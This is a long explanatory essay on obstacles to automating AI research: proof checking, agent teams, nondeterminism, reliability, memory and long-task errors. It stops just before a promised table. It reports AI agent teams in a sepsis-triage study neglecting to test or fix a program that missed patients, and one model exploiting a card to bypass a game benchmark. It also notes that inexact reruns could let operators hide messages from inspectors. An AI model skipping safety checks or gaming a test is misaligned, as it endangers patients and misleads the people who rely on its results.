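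Checking the proof took another 17 hours. GPT-6 Astra rewrote it in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step, so correctness didn't depend on a vote among agents that miss the same errors. Thousands of agents could pursue wrong ideas with no harm except the expense, because an invalid proof would not pass. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended to prove, as Quanta Magazine explains.

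Understanding the proof is taking longer. Mathematicians told NPR later in September that they believed the 166-page manuscript was correct but had so far learned very little from it. If people insist on understanding each discovery before anyone builds on it, human reading speed will limit the pace of research, however many copies there are. Copies could instead build on a verified result immediately, but their human colleagues would then fall further behind.

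### Why a team may check less than one agent

Most work has no test as good as Lean, so the workers have to check it. Sotala suggested that copies with the same goals and no self-interest could cooperate perfectly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a problem that shared goals do not prevent.

Researchers gave the same programming job either to one agent or to a team of nine, all running the same Claude model from Anthropic. In the team, a project manager split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case would be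 fatal. The two goals were incompatible by design. Meeting the 95% target meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did, and using a more capable model doesn't reliably make a team safer. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12–17 points for the others.

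The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient data, to notice that it was missing cases, and to try to fix the problem if they did notice. Agents in teams tended to work only on the part they were given. Across all the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. In the news task, this explanation held up consistently for only one model.

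The way the work was divided caused the sepsis result. Shared blind spots can't be the main reason, because the same model did much better when it worked alone. Social psychologists call this kind of failure diffusion of responsibility, as when each of many bystanders leaves it to someone else to call an ambulance.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system did not close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

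The experiments tested only Claude models, and only on tasks where safety competed with another goal, so they don't show that teams overlook more mathematical or scientific errors. But AI research also consists of parts that have to work together. Suppose each of 10,000 copies improves one component of a training system, and every component passes its own test. The improvements may still interfere with one another, and the company will find out only if some copy has the job of training a model with all of them.

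## Whether current AI systems repeat themselves

A chatbot that gets the same question twice will often give two different answers, even though language models run on classical machines, which repeat a calculation exactly. Engineers now know why this happens and can make a model deterministic, though it then runs somewhat slower. Making a model deterministic doesn't make it succeed every time at a task it can do, and that kind of consistency matters much more than determinism for handing research over to AI.

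### Why the same question gets different answers

Most of the variation in a model's answers comes from the random choice of tokens, which developers control with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but the answer can still change because rounding can differ between runs.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 23.4 and −1,230.

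1. If it starts with 1,230 + 23.4, it gets 1,253.4, which it rounds to 1,250. Adding −1,230 leaves 20.
2. If it starts with 1,230 − 1,230, it gets 0. Adding 23.4 gives 23.4.

AI chips use binary digits, but the order of additions matters for them too. A model adds up a huge number of products for each token, so a different order slightly changes the probabilities it computes. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks higher.

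A chip's cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but the software that computes a language model's next token normally avoids operations whose result depends on which core finishes first. A chip that multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that the cores' unpredictable timing is rarely why the order changes, although it is a common explanation.

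A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which it adds numbers changes with the size of the batch. With a large batch, each core can work out whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the rounding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which concerns a widely used program for running language models, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest cause.

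*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that results are identical to the last bit as long as the batch size, the software and the type of chip stay the same. Different chips of the same type gave the same results, and the content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The only exception was some software for compressed models, in which cores add their results in whatever order they finish. A server is therefore nearly always deterministic if the whole batch counts as its input, but a user who sends one of the requests repeatedly can still get different answers, because the batch size can change.

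### One prompt, a thousand times

Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights. The temperature was zero and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so the model was consistent on this point even though its output was not deterministic. Once two answers differ by a word, the model is continuing different texts, so they can drift further apart.

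The researchers then changed the software so that it added numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. To measure the slowdown, they had a smaller model write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new version. Improving one component cut the time to 42 seconds, 62% longer than with the standard software.

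The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which only one of 11 requests needed a deterministic answer. All 11 had to use the slower software, and the server's output fell by 56%. This may be why companies have mostly used deterministic answers for debugging and verification instead of everyday service.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, reduced the slowdown by keeping most of the fast software. Many fast routines give the same result for every batch size, but the server chooses between routines according to the batch. The researchers held constant the few values that determine this choice. Their system took 4–17% longer per token than normal on two models, while the deterministic modes already built into popular programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. But operators have to tune the system for the traffic they expect, and settings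 tuned for one kind of traffic can be about four times as slow on another.

Xin and colleagues also tested how much the variation affects correctness. When they changed only the server load, the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

### How rounding changes test scores

Rounding has larger effects on models that reason at length before answering. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models at a temperature of zero in three number formats. For each format, it used 12 setups, covering every combination of two chip types, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The formats included BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, and FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven.

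One reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the 12 setups with BF16. The standard deviation was 5.7 points with FP16, a slightly more precise 16-bit format, and zero with FP32. The length of the model's answers in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem.

In one case, the model's two most likely next words were "know" and "have". On one setup "know" was more likely, by 49.75% to 43.91%, and on another "have" was more likely, by 46.65% to 46.64%. Many near-ties like this will occur when a model writes thousands of tokens.

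The 9.2-point figure exaggerates the problem, because the competition has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's score had a standard deviation of about one point. But developers use small tests to decide whether a new training method works, and a five-point improvement on 30 problems could come entirely from a change of chip.

Calculating in FP32 takes more time and memory. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits only for the calculation, which saves some of the memory. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that switching between the two 16-bit formats can also change the answer, although a single request repeats exactly within either one.

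### Succeeding on every attempt

For most work, two answers can differ in wording as long as both are right. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of consistent success called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on all of k attempts, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, it succeeds on all k attempts with probability pᵏ. At 90% per attempt, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

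| Success per attempt | All eight attempts | At least one of eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 43% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 92% | over 99.99% |

Two agents that both average 90% can behave very differently. One might have a 90% chance of success on every task, which gives a pass^8 of 43%. The other might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth, which gives a pass^8 of 90%. A company could give the second agent those nine tasks and stop checking them, but it would have to keep checking all of the first agent's work.

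The τ-bench test has agents deal with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only about 25% of them. If it had had an independent 61% chance on every attempt at every task, that figure would have been about 2%, so it must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely on others.

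### How consistent agents were in 2026

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave newer models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking, refunding an order or giving an employee access to a program. Each model attempted each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the company's records ended up exactly right, with no unwanted changes. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows how often each model succeeded on tasks it failed at least once.

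| Model | All attempts | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Attempts at the remaining tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 21% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score, but GPT-6 Astra is far more consistent. It solved nearly half the tasks every time and seldom solved the others. Kimi-K3 solved most tasks in about half of its attempts, and it solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies can differ between attempts.

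Leading models did better on *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), where agents must complete a long series of dependent requests to other programs. Requiring success on all five attempts, instead of averaging across them, lowered their scores by only 1.8–3.8 points, compared with 26 points for one small model. The best model solved 86% of the tasks on all five attempts. Coding agents were less consistent on *SWE Atlas* (2026), where they solved two to three times as many tasks at least once in three attempts as they solved in all three.

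Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton found low consistency even in recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Reliability improved slightly on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on more open-ended tasks, such as finding information on the web. The agents coped well with simulated technical faults, but rewording the instructions lowered some models' scores.

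In the Princeton tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which seems to contradict *APIFlow-Bench*. The results probably differ because the Princeton score, unlike pass^5, also counts consistent failure as consistency, and weak models fail consistently more often.

AI agents can fail very consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of analysis tasks. On one type of task, 11 of the agents never got all three attempts right, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks. On another type, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts at every task it solved at least once.

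Inconsistency like this delays handing AI research over to agents, since people can't leave an agent unsupervised unless its failures are rare, harmless or easy to detect. Long tasks make this requirement stricter because errors compound.

### Chips that give wrong answers without warning

Rounding follows fixed rules, but a damaged chip can calculate wrongly. If the chip gives no sign of the error, engineers call it silent data corruption. This is what Turing called an error of functioning. Large training runs now use so many chips that silent data corruption happens regularly.

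*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six of them to silent corruption. Llama 3 was training on about 16,000 chips, so there was roughly one detected error per 400 years of chip time. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

A later run on about 32,000 chips had 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical faults, 5.5% of all interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that engineers traced all 37 to seven host machines, after investigations lasting from several hours to several days. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about.

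These figures include only detected errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later changes to the weights and leave lasting damage. An undetected error can therefore lower the quality of the finished model, and every copy of that model will have the same defect. Still, the companies completed these runs, so the faults have raised the cost of training without preventing it.

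### What exact repetition is good for

Determinism makes faulty chips easier to find. If a machine carries out the same training steps twice and gets different results, the cause could be either a fault or a change in the order of additions. Deterministic software fixes that order, so the cause has to be a fault. To find faulty machines, the engineers of the 32,000-chip run built a deterministic training procedure that runs on a single machine. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software from the Chinese company DeepSeek that makes both training and use deterministic with little loss of speed. When a model's error suddenly jumps during training, researchers can use this software to reproduce the jump, which helps them find its cause.

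Exact repetition can also keep training from collapsing in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and the learning algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Usually one program generates the attempts and another calculates the changes to the model's weights. The programs round differently, so the second assigns the attempts slightly different probabilities from the first. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, this mismatch made training collapse partway through. Either making the two programs agree to the last bit or applying a statistical correction prevented the collapse.

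A deterministic test is less useful for comparing two models or training methods. It gives the same score every time, but the score still depends on a few near-ties that could have gone the other way. Yuan and colleagues recommend running each model many times with random sampling and reporting the average score and its margin of error. They recommend a single run in FP32 only when researchers lack the computing power for repeated runs.

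Determinism is most valuable when one party doesn't trust another. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers rival countries that have agreed to restrain AI development. An inspector could rerun a sample of a data centre's declared calculations and compare the results. If the results only had to match approximately, the operator could hide messages or undeclared work in the small differences. Requiring an exact match rules this out, and doesn't require slower software. The operator only has to record the batch size at each step and some details of the hardware and software, which seldom change.

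Researchers could check an AI scientist's calculations in the same way. A rerun would confirm that the machine produced the result, but not that the result is true, because it would repeat any error in the conclusion.

Variation helps in a search for a solution, whether the attempts come from many copies or from one agent trying again. On *APIFlow-Bench*, even the weakest model could solve nearly all the tasks when given five attempts. Retrying requires a test for success, and it also requires that a failed attempt does no harm. An agent can keep rerunning a computer program, but it can't take back a payment sent to the wrong person.

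Developers can have both variation and determinism. The random choices come from a formula that starts with a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same choices. Xin and colleagues used fixed seeds to replay a model's attempts bit for bit, even when the batch was different. A laboratory could give 10,000 agents different seeds, let them try different approaches, and later repeat any attempt exactly.

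### What repetition costs in 2026

The AI systems of 2026 are still fully copyable, and they can also be deterministic. Making them deterministic adds 4–17% to the time per token in the best published tests, but if the aim is only to repeat a calculation later, some extra record-keeping is enough. The main benefit for AI research would be faster debugging, which might slightly speed up an intelligence explosion but is unlikely to determine whether one happens.

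The effort needed to get consistent results depends on whether the task has a reliable test. With one, an agent that succeeds half the time can retry until it passes, which takes two attempts on average and at most seven in more than 99% of cases. Without one, people have to keep checking the work until the agents improve.

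## What current AI systems remember and forget

People who get a task wrong usually do better the next time. If an AI agent that fails half its attempts learned from its mistakes in the same way, it might become much more consistent after a week of work. Agents could barely learn this way in 2025, but some measurements from late 2026 show real improvement.

An AI system built on a language model can keep information in its weights, in its context window, or in files and databases outside the model.

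| Place | Retention | Recall | How new information gets in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Exact until someone trains the model further | Fast, but often fails | Training |
| Context window | Exact until the session ends or the software shortens the text | Varies between models when the text is very long | Somebody adds text |
| Files and databases | Exact and permanent | Depends on finding the right entry | The system or a person writes an entry |

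All three retain information exactly but can fail to recall it. I. J. Good expected this in 1965, and considered storage a solved problem and recall the hard part.

### How much fits in the weights

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information small language models can store. They trained the models on random sequences of tokens because a model can predict much of ordinary text from grammar and general knowledge, without having seen it before. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorize them.

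Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Choosing one of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits.

1. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down each sequence with the model's help. A token that the model gives a probability of p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a sequence the model predicts with near certainty takes almost none.
2. They subtracted the result from 704. If a sequence now takes only 204 bits, the model has stored the other 500.
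3. They added up the stored bits over the whole training set.
4. They repeated this with larger training sets until the total stopped rising.

The total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights stored about 25 million bits, enough for 36,000 complete sequences. Its weights were 16-bit numbers, and 32-bit weights stored only about 9% more on average.

How much a model can store per weight depends on the material. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 for random labels. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could hold 450 gigabytes, which is 450 times what Good thought a person could learn in a lifetime.

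Models still train on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it can store only about one bit per 500 tokens. Such a model has to drop nearly all the details and keep the patterns that many texts share. In experiments with real text, small models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, and started to generalize only when the training set grew beyond it.

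### Storing a text without being able to recite it

Morris and colleagues also tested whether models could recite what they had stored, by giving a model the first part of a training text and checking whether it continued the text exactly. In a second test, they tried to tell from the model's predictions whether a text had been in the training set, since a model usually predicts a text better if it has trained on it. Guessing scores 0.5 on this second test, and a perfect result scores 1.

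In some cases the second test scored 0.97 even though the model could not recite any of the texts. The weights had kept a trace of each text strong enough to identify it but too weak to reproduce it. People have similar traces, which let them relearn a forgotten list faster than they learn a new one.

A model can reproduce a text without having stored it. Models with large training sets completed texts they had trained on about as often as texts they had never seen. Some texts are easy to predict. For example, a model that can add will complete a sum correctly even if it has never seen that sum.

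### Why new training overwrites old

A small example shows why developers can't simply keep training a model on whatever it encounters. Suppose a network predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by one weight and adding a second weight if it is night. The network has learned that daytime rides cost €2 per kilometre, so its distance weight is 2, and its night weight is still 0. It then trains on a single night ride of 1 km that cost €5.

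1. The network predicts €2, which is €3 too low.
2. Both weights affected the prediction, so the learning algorithm raises both of them by half the error. The distance weight becomes 3.5 and the night weight 1.5.
3. The network now predicts €5 for the night ride, which is correct.
4. For a daytime ride of 1 km it now predicts €3.50, although it had the right answer before.

The network could have stored both prices, since weights of 2 and 3 would have fitted every ride. But the algorithm only reduced the error on the current ride, and nothing about that ride indicated that the distance weight was already right. This loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery to 1989, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that large language models still have the problem.

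IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three remedies, each of which would work for the taxi network. Replay mixes old examples with new ones, and if training alternates between day and night rides, the network's weights settle at 2 and 3. Regularization makes important weights harder to change, so the night weight would change most. Developers can also add new weights for the new material and leave the old ones unchanged.

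Each remedy has a drawback. Replay requires storing old data and processing it again, and protecting old weights leaves the model less freedom to learn. Adding weights makes the system larger with every new subject, although a small addition can store a fair amount of information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 2 bits per weight for an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an existing model. This may be an underestimate. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million weights could store about 20 million bits.

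Brains seem to avoid the problem by learning at two speeds. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network. AI developers instead train a model in a few large stages and then freeze its weights. They can go back to an older copy of the weights, but that copy lacks whatever the newer one has learned.

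### When more context makes a model play worse

A model can use anything in its context window immediately, without training. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 has a window of 1 million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words of English. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read that much. A model with that much text in its window still has to pick out the few passages that matter for its next step.

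Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* provides some evidence on how well models cope with tasks too long for their context window. Agents play an obscure board game ten times in a row and try to achieve 21 objectives. An experienced person needs two to four hours per playthrough. The record of play soon outgrows the window, so the software regularly replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at about 90% of the full window, usually 880,000 to 950,000 tokens.

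| Model | Change in score with the longer context |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | +11.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.3 |

Only Claude Fable 5 benefited from keeping more of the record. GPT-5.5's score fell by the equivalent of nearly three objectives with the longer context. The scores also depend on strategy, so they don't show how often a model misses a particular passage. But they do show that a model with a million-token window can't necessarily use everything in it.

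### Notes and databases

A file on a disk doesn't fade, so a system that writes everything down has perfect retention. Turing's 1951 design for a learning machine worked this way, with a complete list of experiences and indexes for finding the relevant ones. A modern agent writes down only what it chooses to, has to find it again later, and should correct it when it turns out to be wrong.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works in six kinds of task. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names. The database lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers such oddities can answer later questions with fewer searches, which earns a higher score. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

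The researchers ran each system with and without its memory of earlier questions, and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The largest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full text of its earlier work in the context window. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full text and 7.8% with a notepad. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything beats dedicated memory systems, but GPT-5.4 did just as well, gaining 20.2%, with a system that automatically stored memories and retrieved the ten most relevant at each step. Keeping the full text also becomes impossible once the work no longer fits in the window, and these tasks were much shorter than a real job.

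Results varied widely between tasks. One system gained 65% on sales forecasting, but no system learned much from a series of medical studies, where misleading correlations hid the real pattern.

The agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. An independent audit of Epoch AI's test in July 2026 also found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes about particular games instead of lessons about strategy. Exact retention was partly a disadvantage for these agents, because an outdated note stays as clear as a correct one, while unused human memories tend to fade.

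### The case that learning is the bottleneck

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument that these weaknesses hold AI back more than poor reasoning does, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human abilities. Patel thinks people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements, and less because of their raw intelligence.

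Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the podcast. They did simple jobs, such as tidying transcripts, at about a five out of ten, and there was no good way to help them improve. Human editors, by contrast, got better by noticing what the audience liked. When Patel wrote an essay with a model and kept rewriting its paragraphs, its suggestions eventually became good, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended.

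Patel compares writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each make one attempt and leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from the notes. No student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

The saxophone comparison somewhat understates the value of notes, because each new student starts with no skill, while a language model starts with a great deal. A model with notes is more like a substitute teacher who gets a page about the class, which is useful. The comparison works better for skills that nobody can put into words, such as an editor's sense of when a joke has gone on too long. Summaries can also leave out what matters. Patel describes a coding agent that undid a hard-won improvement because the summary of its earlier work didn't mention the reason for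 it.

According to Transformer, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that fit Patel's argument. It compares two models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
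| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| All ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

The storage tests include remembering the name of someone the system met yesterday and the ending of a story it read. Both models scored zero on these tests, even though reasoning had improved a lot between the two. For retrieval, both got four of the six points for producing words and ideas quickly, and none of the four for not making up facts.

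Hendrycks and colleagues gave no credit for long context windows or search tools, which they call "capability contortions" because these make up for a missing ability. Excluding such aids makes sense for comparing a model with an unaided human mind. It is less useful for predicting what AI can do in research, where it hardly matters whether an agent remembers last week's experiment or looks it up. Human scientists also keep laboratory notebooks because they can't remember all their results.

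### Could AI research do without it?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought something else limited the models on most tasks. At the time, they could not match a programmer who had three hours for a task, which is too little time to learn much on the job.

Greenblatt thinks people learn better than AI systems because they judge more reliably whether they have done something well and learn more from each example. Both are differences of degree, and developers can partly make up for them with more data and computing power. Developers can spend this much on training a model because they train it once and then run many copies. Greenblatt therefore expected AI to take over all of AI research before it could learn as efficiently as a person.

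One contributor to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, suggested a stopgap in which developers train a model further on its recent work every week, and eventually every day. Catastrophic forgetting makes this difficult, though replay should help. The contributor also expected that once AI could do most of the programming, research would speed up enough to soon produce a better method of continual learning. On either view, continual learning is not necessary for an intelligence explosion to begin.

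OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 supports this. The agents used about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, 130,000 times as many as fit in a context window of 1 million tokens. They passed on their progress in writing, and their weights changed only when OpenAI switched them to a better model. Agents that finish in four days have to remember their work for much less time than a mathematician who spends five years on a problem.

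Mathematics may be unusually well suited to this way of working, because an agent can write down a proven result completely and the next agent can rely on it without knowing how anyone found it. Experienced AI researchers also have a sense of which experiments are worth running, which is much harder to pass on in a message.

### What agents could learn by late 2026

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 1, 2026) reported little evidence that models learned from repeated play. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing an agent's result after eight practice games with its result in a separate run without practice. By October the finding was out of date. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the 21 objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved two or three more. Because their weights were frozen, the agents must have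 learned through their notes and summaries.

Scores also rose for other reasons. GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models, partly by finding a card that let it bypass much of the game. Epoch AI has since banned the card, and the best models now do better on average than the median human player. But longer practice doesn't seem to help the models much, since extending the runs from ten games to 18 had little effect, while people can take dozens of games to master the game.

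Results from another game support the same conclusion. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that access to a file of notes improved Claude Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Much of the recent progress may therefore come from models getting better at taking and using notes, with no change in how they store the notes.

Office work is harder. The *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 series of five assignments, where later assignments build on earlier ones. In one series, an agent works out which bugs affect a company's chip, repairs them, then writes a warning for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 86% of the first assignments when it had a second try with feedback, but completed only 23% of the series. If every assignment had been as easy for it as the first, it would have completed about 47%.

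These figures don't show how much of the drop comes from poor memory, because the later assignments also have more requirements, and the test includes no runs in which agents start each series without their earlier notes. The software that manages a model's memory and tools clearly affects the results. Six models passed an average of 28% of assignments with one such program and 17% with another.

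### Models that change their own weights

Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* (October 2026) reports that the weights of released models are still frozen. It also describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which models wrote their own training notes and used them to update their weights. With this method, a small model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%.

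Google researchers proposed a different approach in *Nested Learning* (2025), which treats a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds, somewhat like the hippocampus and neocortex. Fast parts adapt to the current text, slower ones pick up lasting patterns, and the deepest hardly change. According to IBM, the researchers' test model, Hope, predicted text better than a standard network and was good at finding single facts hidden in long documents. But Gabe Goodhart, who works on AI at IBM, said the results do not solve the problem of forgetting. *VisionHOPE* (September 2026) extended the method to images and limited the size of each update to keep learning stable.

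Companies also have reasons to keep weights frozen. Goodhart pointed out that people trust a model partly because it works today as it did yesterday, and a model that keeps learning could treat different users differently. A safety test before release would also reveal less about how such a model behaves a month later.

Learning in the weights could still greatly affect the pace of progress. Patel expects copies of a model to learn different jobs and combine what they have learned, so that a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thinks such a system might soon become superintelligent even if nobody improved its algorithms. However, combining the copies by averaging their weights works badly once those weights have drifted far apart. Greenblatt adds that learning as efficiently as a person might take so much computing power that progress would be slower than Patel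 suggests.

In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that continual learning would arrive gradually, with early versions in 2026 and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years away. The progress with notes fits the first part of that forecast. If the second part is also right, AI systems will lack human-level learning for years, and an intelligence explosion in that time would depend on frozen models, good notes and frequent retraining.

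## How errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent that keeps good notes can still fail at a long task because of a single mistake it never notices. An AI research project takes people weeks or months and involves thousands of steps, so even a very low error rate could stop agents from finishing one without supervision.

### What a small error rate does over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.999, it completes 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. To have even odds of completing a million steps, it needs an error rate below about seven in 10 million.

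| Errors per step | Steps the agent completes half the time |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can work on tasks about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests of short tasks can hide this. Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it increases the length of task the agent can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

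The formula assumes that errors are independent. In practice they often cluster, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and gets 0.2% of steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but it completes 1,000 steps without an error 57% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the agent never fixes a mistake. Programmers constantly fix theirs, and so do agents that run their code and read the error messages. If an agent makes an error once in 1,000 steps but finds and fixes 90% of its errors, it completes 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) warns that models prompted to reconsider an answer sometimes replace a correct one with a wrong one.

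### Measuring tasks by human working time

Real tasks don't consist of equal steps, so researchers measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

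METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

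A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table combines estimates from METR (2026) with a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

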